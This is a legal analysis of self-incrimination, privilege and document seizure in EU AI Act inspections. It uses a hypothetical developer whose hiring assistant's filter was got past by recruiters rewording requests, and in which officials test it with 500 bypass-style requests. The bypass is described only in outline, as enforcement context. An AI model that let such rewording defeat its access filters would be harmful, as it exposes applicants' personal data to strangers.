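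In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. According to Constantin's account of that report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Only the formal requests involve compulsion, so the companies may be able to invoke the privilege against self-incrimination from that point on.

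On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said that it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Opening proceedings would not give the Commission a new power to enter the companies' offices. Under the implementing regulation, it can use its powers over models before or after that step, which mainly prepares for a fine. The Commission would then have to notify the company of its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. If the cases concern how the companies assessed and reduced their models' risks, as the reports suggest, the Commission will have to rely on written questions and model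 evaluations. To question engineers in their offices, it would need to identify a breach involving a system that Article 75a covers.

The companies may also argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. Constantin cites lawyers who say this exclusion covers the tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

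The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that the company had not released to anyone. It is weaker for one already on sale, because providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risks of those models, and a later test does not obviously suspend that duty. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That exception may not help the Commission much, because it seems to concern deliberate trials of a product outside the laboratory, and these models reached real organisations by accident.

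The exemption could also limit what the Commission may ask. Article 91 covers information necessary to assess compliance, so a company could refuse questions about a test that the Act does not regulate. But to find out whether the exemption applies, the Commission first needs to know which version of the model the company tested and whether that version was already on the market. Under *Orkem*, those are factual questions, which a company would normally have to answer.

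## Questions that staff of an AI developer could be made to answer

No court has decided what the staff of an AI developer must tell the AI Office. This section therefore describes a hypothetical inspection and uses existing case law to predict which questions staff would have to answer.

In March 2028, AI Office officials arrive unannounced at the Paris office of an American developer. The company sells a hiring assistant, built on its own general-purpose model, that reads job applications for many employers and suggests whom to interview. A filter is meant to stop one employer's recruiters from seeing applications sent to another, but several recruiters have got past it by rewording their requests. Hiring tools count as high-risk under the AI Act, so since December 2027 the company has had to protect new versions against this kind of misuse. The AI Office suspects that the company released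 version 3 in January without this protection. The officials want to question a test engineer and the product manager who signed the release form.

### Twelve questions

The company must answer the first six questions in the table, whichever employee the officials ask. It may refuse to answer the next three under *Orkem*, because answering could mean admitting a breach. The last three are about the product manager's own conduct, and she may refuse to answer them under *DB v Consob* if she could face a criminal-type penalty.

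| Question | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the release of version 3? | Must answer | Names are facts, and the court upheld a demand for names in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* |
| When did you test the filter, and what was the result? | Must answer | The date and the score are facts, even if the filter failed |
| What does "filter bypassed" mean in this log entry? | Must answer | Officials may ask staff to explain a document |
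| Where do you keep the model's weights? | Must answer | A location is a fact, and officials may need the weights to test the version on sale |
| How does the filter decide what to block? | Must answer | Filters are lawful, so describing one admits nothing |
| When did you first hear of a leak, and who told you? | Must answer | Dates and names again |
| Why did you not report the leak? | Company may refuse | The answer could concede a duty to report it |
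| Which required safeguards were missing in January? | Company may refuse | Any answer except "none" admits a breach |
| Does the company think it broke the law? | Company may refuse | An honest answer could be a confession |
| Did you approve the release yourself? | Individual may refuse | A "yes" could link her to an offence |
| Had you seen the failed test when you signed? | Individual may refuse | The answer shows what she knew |
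| Did you ask anyone to leave the leak out of the incident log? | Individual may refuse | A "yes" could suggest that she hid evidence |

If the product manager is at risk, she can probably also refuse to say who approved the release, because she would have to name herself. The company would still have to give her name, which it can take from the release form.

When the engineer explains the log entry, she only helps the officials read a document they already have. If an official then asks, "So the required protection was switched off?", the company may refuse to answer, because the AI Office has to prove that itself.

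The officials may ask only about matters related to the inspection. For example, they can ask where the weights are so that they can test the version the company released. Questions about how well the company protects the weights from theft would concern its duties as a model provider, which an Article 75a inspection does not cover.

The company might object that it tested the filter in December, before the release, and that Article 2(8) excludes such testing from the Act. That is a weak ground for refusing, because the officials want the result to help show whether the version on sale had the required protection, not to check whether the testing was lawful.

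In answering the question about the unreported leak, the company could admit both that the leak was illegal and that it should have reported it. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include a malfunction that leads to "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", according to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Showing job applications to strangers may well break data protection law, so to explain why it did not report the leak, the company might have to say whether it thought the leak was illegal.

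The officials can get most of what they need by asking for facts instead. They can ask when the company learned of the leak, whose applications the recruiters saw, whether the company sent anyone a report and who made that decision. The company must answer these questions, and the AI Office can then argue that the company should have reported the leak.

### Asking an engineer to judge a safety decision

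Suppose the filter failed 4% of its tests, and an official asks the engineer, "Why was that good enough to release?"

The AI Office depends more on answers of this kind than the Commission does in cartel cases, where records of who met whom and what happened to prices afterwards are often enough proof. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the system's risks until the provider can judge the remaining ones acceptable, and a failure rate of 4% does not by itself show whether that judgement was reasonable. The officials need to know what the team was worried about, what else it could have done, and why it did not reduce the risks further.

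The competition cases differ on whether a company must answer questions that ask for its opinion. In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke*, the court annulled a question that required the company to assess decisions the Commission regarded as possible infringements. In *Buzzi Unicem*, the General Court upheld a question asking how the company thought its margins should be calculated, although Advocate General Wahl criticised the court's reasoning. Asking staff how best to measure the filter's failure rate resembles the question in *Buzzi Unicem*, while asking them whether 4% was acceptable is closer to the one in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke*.

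The AI Office has an argument that the Commission lacked in those cases. An agreement meant to fix prices is illegal even if prices never rise, so a company that states the purpose of its agreement may be admitting the infringement. But a system without a required safeguard breaks the AI Act whatever anyone intended. If the engineer says that the team released version 3 because a large customer was waiting, she has given a motive without admitting that a safeguard was missing. The motive might lead to a larger fine, but *Orkem* protects a company from having to admit that an infringement exists, and it is unclear whether that protection extends to admitting how serious the infringement was.

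This argument works less well where the duty itself requires a judgement. If the engineer answers, "We all knew 4% was too high," she has come close to admitting that the company never judged the risk acceptable. So the company should be able to refuse a question that asks her to evaluate the decision. It would still have to answer narrower ones:

- What failure rate had the company set as its limit before the test?
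- Which other fixes did the team consider, and how long would each have taken?
- What reasons did the team write down at the time?

It could refuse to say whether 4% was safe enough, or whether the engineer would make the same decision today.

The narrower questions would give the AI Office most of what it needs if the team kept good records. If it did not, the company would be worse off than Mannesmann was, because the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document how it managed the risks, while a cartel has no duty to keep minutes. The AI Office could fine the company for the missing records without asking the engineer to reconstruct them.

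The AI Office can also order a company to give "explanations relating to" its AI systems, under Article 75a(6) as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. That covers how the filter works and why it let certain requests through. The wording does not clearly cover why managers released the system, and the AI Office would be stretching it by using such an order to avoid the limits in *Orkem*.

A company may want to explain its decision anyway. If it says nothing, the officials will draw their own conclusions from a failed test and a signed release form. The EU could encourage franker answers with a use limit, such as barring the AI Office from relying on an engineer's explanation when it fines the company. The AI Act has no such rule, so an engineer's detailed account of a mistake may help prevent another, but the AI Office could also use it as evidence against the company.

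### When employees risk punishment themselves

The AI Act does not appear to let the AI Office fine an engineer or product manager for refusing to answer or for lying. The fines and daily penalties apply to "operators", which do not include employees. A provider can be a natural person, though, so a programmer who sold a hiring tool under her own name could be fined personally.

Staff may still face consequences for how they behave in an inspection. The company may discipline an employee whose false answer leads to a fine. National authorities must help the officials if any "natural or legal person" obstructs an inspection, so the police may intervene if an engineer blocks the door to the server room. If a French authority inspects on the AI Office's behalf, any penalties for individuals would depend on French law.

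Criminal law is the greater danger. The Paris prosecutor's office announced in May that it had asked judges to place Elon Musk, Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Musk owns the social network X, and Yaccarino used to run it. Much of the case is about Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's company xAI. The suspected offences include spreading AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented, denying crimes against humanity with Grok's help, and processing personal data without keeping it secure. X denies any wrongdoing, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026).

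The data security offence might also apply to the hiring assistant. A prosecutor could ask whether someone who knowingly released it with a leaky filter had failed to secure the applicants' data. The product manager has reason to worry because she signed the release form. The engineer has much less to fear if she ran the test properly and reported the failure.

The product manager can claim the privilege against self-incrimination only if her risk of prosecution is more than theoretical. Under the Strasbourg court's test in *De Legé*, she must already face a criminal charge or expect one. Article 75a(8) limits how her answers can be used, which reduces her risk but does not remove it, because a prosecutor might still use her answers as a lead. Her claim would be much stronger if the police had already searched the same office.

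Such an overlap is realistic. The Commission was already investigating Grok's deepfakes when police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026 (Corbet, 2026, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation over child abuse*). An employee in that position could face similar questions from two authorities and have different rights with each.

If the product manager wants to stay silent, she should say that she is declining to answer because she could face prosecution. She may have to think of this herself, because Article 75a requires the officials to tell the company about the possible fines but does not require them to warn an employee that she may have a right to silence.

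### Voluntary and compelled interviews in the X case

The French prosecutors opened their investigation in January 2025 over suspected manipulation of X's algorithm, and later extended it to Grok. On 3 February 2026 they had X's Paris offices searched. Parquet de Paris (2026) announced the same day that it had invited Musk and Yaccarino to "voluntary interviews" on 20 April and summoned employees to appear as witnesses the same week. It said the interviews would let the two managers explain their position and any measures they planned in order to comply with the law.

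In France, police can question suspects in a voluntary interview. According to the Ministère de la Justice's *Déclaration des droits* (2023), a form that police give to suspects, interviewees have a right to know which offence they are suspected of and may leave at any time. They must identify themselves but may then stay silent, and they can have a lawyer if the offence carries a prison sentence.

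Service-public.fr's official guide *Audition des témoins au cours d'une enquête pénale* (2020) explains that a witness in a preliminary inquiry must attend, and that the police can fetch one who doesn't if the prosecutor agrees. They can keep the witness for up to four hours if the inquiry requires it. The witness need not say anything, but has no right to a lawyer.

Musk could therefore lawfully stay away, while an X engineer who was not a suspect had to attend. Musk did not appear, and the prosecutors told AFP that people's absence was "not an obstacle" to the investigation, according to *Elon Musk snubs Paris prosecutors' summons over X and Grok*.

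On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Since then, any X engineer called as a witness before one of these judges must swear an oath and answer the questions. According to the French guide, refusing to testify carries a fine of €3,750, and false testimony carries up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. If there is serious evidence against the witness, the judge must treat them as an "assisted witness" instead.

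Musk's position also changed. If he ignores a summons from the judges, they can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing him under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Getting him to a French courtroom would be harder. The US Justice Department had refused to help the French investigators, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity” in spreading child* (Petrequin, 2026). *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) describes a book in which the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for formal charges against Musk in late August, so the judges had apparently not yet brought any.

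| Interview | Must the person attend? | Must the person answer? | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in an AI Office inspection | The officials come to the office | The company risks a fine if not, unless a right to refuse applies | The company's lawyer may attend, but officials need not wait long |
| Suspect in a French voluntary interview | No | No | Yes, if the offence carries a prison sentence |
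| Witness in a French preliminary inquiry | Yes | No | No |
| Witness before a French investigating judge | Yes | Yes, under oath | No |

A witness who refuses to answer a French judge risks a personal fine, whereas a product manager who refuses to answer in an AI Office inspection would cost her employer money. That may frighten her less, but it still puts pressure on her to answer even when she has good reason not to.

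The AI Act also lets the AI Office ask for information about a system by simple request, and answering is voluntary. A company might be tempted to reply with a list of the protections it plans to add, much as the French prosecutors invited Musk and Yaccarino to do. The list could suggest that the company lacked those protections before, and the company would struggle to invoke *Orkem* because nobody forced it to answer.

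### Who speaks for the company, and what its lawyer can do

The company can offer its Paris manager as a spokesperson, but the officials don't have to accept. Article 75a lets them question representatives or staff, so they can go directly to the engineer. If she doesn't know why the company kept quiet about the leak, she should say so, because the company could be fined for giving misleading information if she guesses wrong.

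The company may also find it harder to correct an employee's mistakes than in a competition case, because Article 75a has no equivalent of the rule that gives a company time to correct an unauthorised employee's answer. The company should still ask for a copy of the recording and send corrections promptly. It can argue that its rights of defence require the AI Office to consider them.

Article 75a does not mention lawyers either. But in *Hoechst*, a competition case from 1989, the Court of Justice held that a company has a right to legal representation from the preliminary inquiry onwards. The same right should apply in an AI Act inspection, because the company's answers can lead to a fine there too.

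A lawyer in the room can ask the official to clarify a question or explain how it relates to the inspection. If the official asks why nobody reported the leak, the lawyer can object that an answer might admit a breach, have the objection recorded, and offer the relevant dates and names instead. The lawyer can also ask for time to answer a complicated question in writing. Article 75a allows both oral and written explanations but does not specify who chooses the form, so the officials may insist on an immediate answer.

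The lawyer should not tell the engineer what she saw or answer for her when the officials want her own account. A lawyer who objects to every question, even one about the date of the test, may also lead the AI Office to conclude that the company is obstructing the inspection.

The company's lawyer does not necessarily represent the employees. If the company plans to say that the product manager ignored its rules, she needs her own lawyer. Anything she tells the company's lawyer may be privileged, but the privilege usually belongs to the company, which can show her account to the AI Office.

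### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

The company cannot use trade secrecy as a reason to refuse to explain its filter. Article 75a lets officials examine data and ask for explanations, and makes no exception for trade secrets. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets also leaves intact any rules that require companies to disclose such secrets to public authorities. The AI Act instead protects this information by requiring the authorities to keep it confidential.

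The company may still worry about who will hear the answer. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor companies, and must share what it learns through that work with the relevant national authorities. The company can mark the design as confidential and ask who will have access to it. If one of the experts also advises a rival, the company would have good grounds to object. It could also offer to give the location of the weights in writing instead of aloud in front of everyone, since a careless record of the location might help a thief.

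A confidentiality agreement is an even weaker reason to refuse. The employer cannot avoid its own duty to answer by relying on the engineer's promise not to discuss its technology, or on a contract with someone else, such as a customer whose recruiters got past the filter. In the *Lagardère* case about employees' phones, the General Court held that EU law took precedence over French criminal law, so a private contract is unlikely to override the duty to answer.

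The engineer may still hesitate, because her contract probably allows dismissal for disclosing confidential information and doesn't mention the AI Office. The company can solve this by telling staff in writing, before any inspection, that they may answer officials' lawful questions. If it told them to cite their contracts and say nothing, it would risk a fine for obstruction.

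## Documents and data that could be taken from an AI developer

While the engineer and the product manager answer questions in Paris, other officials search the company's files for documents about version 3 of the hiring assistant. The privilege against self-incrimination protects the company much less here than during questioning. Officials may copy what they find, and under *Orkem* the company must hand over existing documents even if they prove a breach. What officials can obtain therefore depends mainly on whether an item concerns the subject of the inspection and whether legal privilege protects it.

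No court has applied these rules to the AI Act. If the courts follow the competition cases, twelve items from the Paris office would probably sort like this:

| Item | Can officials copy it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for version 3 | Yes | The AI Act makes the company keep it for the authorities |
| Evaluation report on the filter | Yes | It existed before the inspection and shows whether the filter worked |
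| Training logs | Yes, if they concern the assistant | Logs about other uses of the model may fall outside the inspection |
| Model weights | Access for testing, but probably no copy | Officials can test version 3 on the company's own servers |
| Board minutes about the release | Yes, except for outside lawyers' advice | Privilege covers passages that only report such advice |
| Staff chat messages about the filter | Yes | Informal messages are records too |
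| In-house lawyer's memo on the risks of release | Probably yes | *Akzo* excludes lawyers whom the company employs |
| Paris law firm's memo on the same risks | No | The firm is independent and EU-qualified |
| The law firm's notes of its interviews with engineers | No | The firm made them in order to advise the company |
| Safety test that the law firm commissioned | Results probably yes, the firm's advice no | The company needed the test for other reasons too |
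| Draft incident report | Yes | The company did not write it to get legal advice |
| Product manager's conversation with an AI assistant about her legal exposure | Probably yes | An AI assistant is not a lawyer |

The two memos could contain the same paragraph, word for word, and the officials could read only one of them.

### Messages, weights and a chatbot conversation

Suppose the engineer wrote to a colleague in January, "4% is far too high, but sales promised it for Monday." If an official asked her to judge the decision to release version 3, the company could probably refuse the question, but it can't withhold the message, because she wrote it before any official asked.

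Article 75a, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets officials examine and copy "data", and model weights are data. But the weights are the company's most valuable product, and anyone who stole the officials' copy could run the model. The company has a good argument that copying the weights is disproportionate if the officials can test version 3 without moving them.

Staff would probably be most surprised that officials could take the product manager's conversation with the AI assistant. Suppose she typed, "I had seen the failed test when I signed. Could I be prosecuted?" If an official asked her whether she had seen the test, she might be able to stay silent. But she wrote the message voluntarily, and if she used the company's account, officials can get the conversation from the company without putting any pressure on her.

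Legal privilege does not help her much either, since an AI assistant is not an independent lawyer. She might do better if she used it to prepare questions for one, because privilege can cover a client's preparatory papers under the 2007 *Akzo* judgment. She would have to show that this was her only purpose when she typed the question. If she decided to call a lawyer only after reading the assistant's answer, her claim would probably fail for the same reason that the claim over the Akcros memo did. American courts have ruled on such conversations, but no European court appears to have.

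### Documents that the law makes a company write

The law requires AI developers to write much of their paperwork, so the usual reason for letting officials take a document, that nobody forced its author to write it, doesn't apply. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must document how the system works, how it tested the system and how it managed the risks. It must keep this technical documentation for ten years.

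Developers of the most advanced models produce even more documents. Those that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way of complying with the Act, promise to give the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time they release the model. They may redact only what national security laws require. They also record the key decisions in their risk assessments to show the AI Office on request. The AI Office may therefore have a company's own account of its model's dangers before it suspects any wrongdoing.

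The privilege against self-incrimination probably does not cover technical documentation. In *De Legé*, the European Court of Human Rights counted a document as pre-existing if the authorities had not compelled someone to create it for the criminal case. The company wrote its documentation in December because it wanted to sell the hiring assistant and the law required the documentation. There were no proceedings then, and the officials' demand in March did not cause the company to write anything.

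If part of the documentation is missing and the officials order the company to write it now, the new text would not be a pre-existing document. Under *Qualcomm*, the company must still supply it unless doing so would involve admitting an infringement. The company would not admit an infringement by describing how the filter works. A risk assessment due before the release is more of a problem, because its date would show that the company released the assistant without one. The company could refuse to write an assessment of its past decision, but the officials would then record that the required document did not exist. If the company backdated the assessment, it would risk a fine for misleading them.

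#### Incident reports

A report of a serious incident looks more like a compelled statement, because the company writes it for the authorities and risks a fine if it doesn't send it. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 in some of the most serious cases. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

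Most of an incident report is factual, so the company has little ground under *Orkem* to withhold it. Inspectors can make the company say when recruiters saw the wrong applications, how many people were affected and what it did next. It is less clear whether the company must explain the causes. Under the European Commission's code, reports on advanced models should include a root cause analysis, covering "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". Requesting that analysis is close to asking which required safeguards were missing, a question the company could refuse to answer in an inspection. But a safeguard can fail even when the company has complied with the law, so describing the failure is not always an admission of a breach.

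A company that signed the code would also find it hard to argue that it was forced to write the root cause analysis. The Act requires only "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". The rest comes from the code, which the company chose to sign, and *Orkem* does not protect what a company volunteers.

The code states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The firm compares it to data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. The statement may help a company's reputation, but it does not stop the AI Office from using the facts in the report as evidence. It may even help the AI Office, because *Orkem* protects companies only from forced admissions.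 The AI Office can argue that if a report is not an admission, a company has no reason to refuse to write one.

#### The comparison with the driver's form

*O'Halloran and Francis* is the European Court of Human Rights case that helps regulators most. The court allowed police to require a car's keeper to name the driver. Like a motorist, an AI developer has chosen a regulated activity that can harm others, and it knows about the reporting duty before it starts. The AI Office could add that only the developer has the records needed to explain what its system did.

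But an incident report contains much more than a driver's name, and the pressure to supply it is greater. In the European Court of Human Rights case *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom*, a car's keeper who refused to name the driver risked a fine of up to £1,000 and penalty points or a driving ban, whereas the AI Act allows fines of millions of euros. The case also concerned two individuals, and the court has not decided whether a company can refuse to report its own offence.

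The courts would probably uphold the duty to report. A company would have a better argument against the use of its report to punish it. Dutch law already makes this distinction for individual taxpayers. As the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *De Legé*, the Dutch Supreme Court held in 2013 that a judge may order a taxpayer to make statements for tax purposes, but that the state should not use those statements to fine or prosecute the taxpayer. An equivalent rule for incident reports would let the AI Office use a report to get the filter repaired, but not to fine the company for the leak.

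The AI Act contains no such rule. Article 75a(8) limits the use of information to the purposes of the Act, but only if the authorities collected it "pursuant to this Article". A company sends its incident report under Article 73, so even that weak limit may not apply to the report.

#### The draft that nobody sent

The officials in Paris find a draft incident report, dated 20 January, that the company never sent. It describes the leak and ends, "We have to send this by the 30th."

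The company could refuse to explain why it did not report the leak, but inspectors might infer the reason from the draft. The company would have only a weak argument that the draft is a compelled statement because Article 73 required it. A company that ignored the duty to report can hardly say that the duty forced it to write the draft. The Act also requires a report, not drafts of one, and the draft's last sentence was the writer's own comment.

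The draft would be privileged only if its author wrote it exclusively to get an outside lawyer's advice on whether to report. Under *Akzo*, the company would probably lose its claim to privilege if the author also sent the draft to the product team for comments.

### Testing the assistant and questioning it

On the second day, the officials ask for access to version 3. They type 500 requests that a recruiter might use to get past the filter, and 20 of them produce applications sent to another employer. None of those 20 outputs existed before the officials typed their requests, so the company's own product has generated new evidence against it.

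No European ruling decides whether such output is more like an object that officials examine or an answer that they extract. *The Right to Avoid Self-incrimination* (Van Cleynenbreugel, 2024) comes closest to addressing the question. It describes a hypothetical competition authority whose software communicates with a company's pricing software, which might then reveal incriminating information that nobody at the company meant to share.

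Van Cleynenbreugel suggests comparing the software to an employee, since EU competition law treats both as part of the company. But the comparison does not settle whether the company's right covers the software's answers, because the Court of Justice has not confirmed that it covers employees' answers. It is also unclear whether an exchange between two programs involves compulsion. If the right does apply, Van Cleynenbreugel adds, somebody would have to program the authority's software to respect it.

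The comparison with an object seems better for the officials' 500 requests. The assistant's output is new, but the *Saunders* exception includes breath samples, which don't exist until a driver blows into the device. The result does not depend on what the driver wants to say. Similarly, the company has to provide access to the assistant, but it can't choose whether the filter blocks a request. The AI Office still has to show that the 20 leaks amount to a breach.

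An assistant that produces language can do more than pass or fail a test, though. Suppose the company also has an internal chatbot that can read its emails and meeting notes, and an official wants to use it. The official could type three quite different requests:

- "Find every message that mentions the filter." The chatbot works as a search tool, and the messages it finds already exist. The company would have to hand them over anyway if they were relevant.
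- "Summarise what the board decided about version 3." The summary is new, but the officials can check it against the minutes, which are better evidence.
- "Why did the managers release version 3 when the filter was failing?" The chatbot would have to compose an explanation of the company's motives.

If an official put the last question to a manager, the company could object that the answer might admit a breach. The AI Office should not be able to avoid *Orkem* by asking a chatbot with access to the manager's emails instead. A simpler objection is that the chatbot did not take part in the decision, may be wrong, and was not authorised to speak for the company, so an official who treated its explanation as the company's own would be relying on a guess. The safest course is for officials to use the chatbot only to find documents and to rely on the documents themselves.

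#### Checking the officials' test

Even if the right against self-incrimination does not cover a test result, the company needs a fair chance to dispute it. A small change in the wording of a request can change a model's output, so the company needs the exact requests and settings used. It also needs the full set of results. If a filter worked in 480 of 500 tests, for example, the company needs those 480 results as well as the 20 failures.

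The company should ask for these before the officials leave, because Article 75a doesn't say when it will get them. The rules for evaluating general-purpose models are more detailed but not obviously better for the company. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the company may have no record of the test if officials had its logs switched off. It can see the Commission's file only after the Commission notifies its preliminary findings. It then receives every document mentioned in the findings, minus confidential passages. In general, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the file without redactions, so the engineers who know the model best might not be able to check everything.

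If the officials changed the system first, for example by switching off a safeguard, the result may be weak evidence about the product customers use. The company can also object to an outside evaluator's independence. Before appointing an evaluator, the Commission must consider the evaluator's contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

#### Evidence that only software can find

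Officials can also run their own AI tools on what they collect. A person might read ten thousand chat messages without noticing that a product team stopped mentioning a filter in writing the day after it failed a test. Software could find that pattern in minutes, and the company would have handed over the messages without knowing the pattern was there.

Van Cleynenbreugel finds that under current EU case law the right against self-incrimination does not protect a company here, because the messages are pre-existing documents however the authority analyses them. Van Cleynenbreugel thinks the Court of Justice may extend the right as authorities come to rely on tools for such analysis, and suggests that the hearing officer could review how authorities use them, though the AI Act has no such officer.

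An extension would be hard to justify only because software can find things in documents that the owner missed. Investigators have always been free to notice such things, and reading faster does not put more pressure on the company. The stronger concern is that software makes it easy to collect everything and look for a suspicion afterwards. The limit on the subject of the inspection addresses that concern, as long as officials apply it when they copy the messages as well as when they search them.

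### Safety tests ordered through a law firm

A company reading the table might think that if the Paris law firm's memo is protected, having the firm order the safety tests could protect those too.

Suppose the law firm hired a laboratory in November to test the filter. The laboratory sent its report to the firm, and the firm sent the company a letter of advice with the report attached. Every page is marked "privileged and confidential". The letter is privileged. Whether the report is also privileged depends on whether it meets the two conditions in *AM&S*. The lawyer must be independent, and the communication must serve the client's rights of defence or, since the newer cases on the Charter, at least legal advice.

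The law firm meets the first condition. The company's legal department would not, so a test an in-house lawyer ordered is no better protected than one the engineers ordered. A law firm in California would also be risky, because the Commission spared such firms' advice in *Broadcom* only as an exception.

The purpose of the test causes more difficulty. The laboratory's staff are not lawyers, and the EU courts do not appear to have decided when an expert's report to a law firm is privileged. The closest rule covers a client's working papers, which are privileged only if they exist exclusively to get legal advice. The company would have run the test even if no lawyer had been involved, because it had to test the filter before it could lawfully sell the assistant, and its managers used the result to decide on the release.

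The Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to include signed and dated test reports. If the laboratory's test is the only one, the company must either put the report in the documentation, where the officials can read it, or admit that the documentation is incomplete.

The claim would be much stronger if the law firm ordered a separate test in March, after the AI Office had announced its suspicions, to find out how to defend the company. The company would already have its ordinary test reports and would need the new one only for the dispute.

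Even then, privilege would cover the report but not the filter. Officials could run the same test themselves, or ask the engineer for the results of tests she ran before the release. Logs that the company's servers recorded during the laboratory's test would be harder to classify. The company could argue that they are part of the privileged work. The AI Office could respond that the servers record every session and that nobody created the logs to get legal advice.

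If the officials want the November report immediately, the company should explain why it claims privilege and ask them to seal a copy. It could offer the test results separately from the law firm's letter. It would probably give up little by doing so, since it is likely to lose the argument over the results, and its privilege claim over the letter would be more credible.

### Candour and concealment

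Companies have a serious reason to protect internal safety reviews. A useful review has to describe how a product could fail, often before anyone knows how likely the failure is. An engineer who expects officials to read her report may leave out a worry she can't prove, or mention it only by phone, so the next team won't know about it. A manager might decide not to order an optional test because a bad result would be evidence against the company.

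Inspectors have an equally serious reason to oppose protection. The AI Act often requires a company to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and its internal reviews are the best evidence of how it did so. If a company could make those reviews privileged by sending them through a law firm, the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to do it. Staff who need the results to fix the product might also see fewer of them, because a lawyer who wants to preserve the privilege will limit who receives the report.

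There is little evidence of how large either effect is among AI developers. The American court rulings on Google and Amazon, which Hausfeld cites, show that companies will label ordinary business documents as legal ones when doing so gives them a legal advantage, but not how often safety teams do this. The European Commission's code counts it as a sign of a healthy risk culture when staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. If developers ran such surveys before and after the AI Office's first inspections and published the results, there would be some evidence of how inspections affect candour. Older industries may also offer evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries to see how the United States might design incident reporting for AI.

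The legal duty to keep records weakens the argument for protection, because a company can no longer avoid creating evidence by writing nothing. But the duty doesn't guarantee candor, since a company can complete every section of a risk assessment and still leave out its engineers' concerns.

The European Commission says that incident reporting under Article 73 is meant to detect risks early and ensure accountability. These aims conflict when the person who notices a risk would also be blamed for it. EU aviation law addresses this conflict in Regulation 376/2014, which generally bars member states from bringing proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learn of only because someone reported it. The rule does not protect wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

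A similar rule would suit AI incident reports better than legal privilege does, because the authorities could read the report and warn other companies. It would also hinder the AI Office less than it would hinder the Commission in a cartel case. The Commission can't recreate a dinner between competitors to get new evidence, but AI Office officials can test version 3 again and prove from their own results that the filter leaks.

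To prove what the managers knew in January, they would still need the evaluation report and the staff messages. A use limit should therefore cover the incident report but leave those documents available as evidence.

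## How the answers change in the United States and under a treaty

Suppose the leak in the hiring assistant comes to light at the developer's headquarters in San Francisco, and federal prosecutors suspect a crime. They would probably begin with a grand jury subpoena, an order to give testimony or documents to a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. The company would have less protection against self-incrimination than in Europe, but its in-house lawyers' advice would be confidential.

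### Companies and the people who keep their records

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from compelling anyone in a criminal case "to be a witness against himself". The Supreme Court has held since 1906 that companies do not have this right. An American agency with the power to send written questions can therefore demand answers that a company could withhold under *Orkem*, such as an explanation of why it failed to report a leak. The company has to find someone who can answer for it without incriminating themselves.

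In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered whether the rule covered companies that were barely separate from their owner. Randy Braswell traded in equipment, land and timber under his own name for fifteen years, then set up two companies to do the same business. His wife and mother were the only other directors, and neither had any say in the business. In 1986 a grand jury ordered him, as president, to produce the companies' books. Braswell argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally.

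He lost by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that an employee who keeps a company's records holds them as its agent, so it is the company that hands them over. If the employee could refuse, the company would in effect have the right the Court had always denied it.

Because handing over the books counts as the company's act, prosecutors may not tell a jury that Braswell did it. They may say that his company did, and the jury may infer from his position that he knew what was in them. The restriction therefore gives little protection to a man who ran the whole business. The majority left open whether the rule applies to someone who is a company's only employee and officer, since a jury would guess who had handed over the records. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, objected that the Court was taking a right away from a person in order to preserve the rule that his employer had none.

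If Braswell had never incorporated, he could have tried to show that producing the same ledgers would incriminate him. American law is therefore clearer than EU law on sole traders, though its answer depends on whether the owner has incorporated, which has little to do with the reasons for the right against self-incrimination.

The duty to produce records does not include a duty to talk about them. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that a union official who had failed to produce the union's books could not be forced to say where they were. The product manager would have to deliver the release form and the unsent incident report, but she could refuse to explain them if her answer might incriminate her, even if she were not already a suspect. The right covers any answer, including a name or a date, that could supply a link in the chain of evidence against her.

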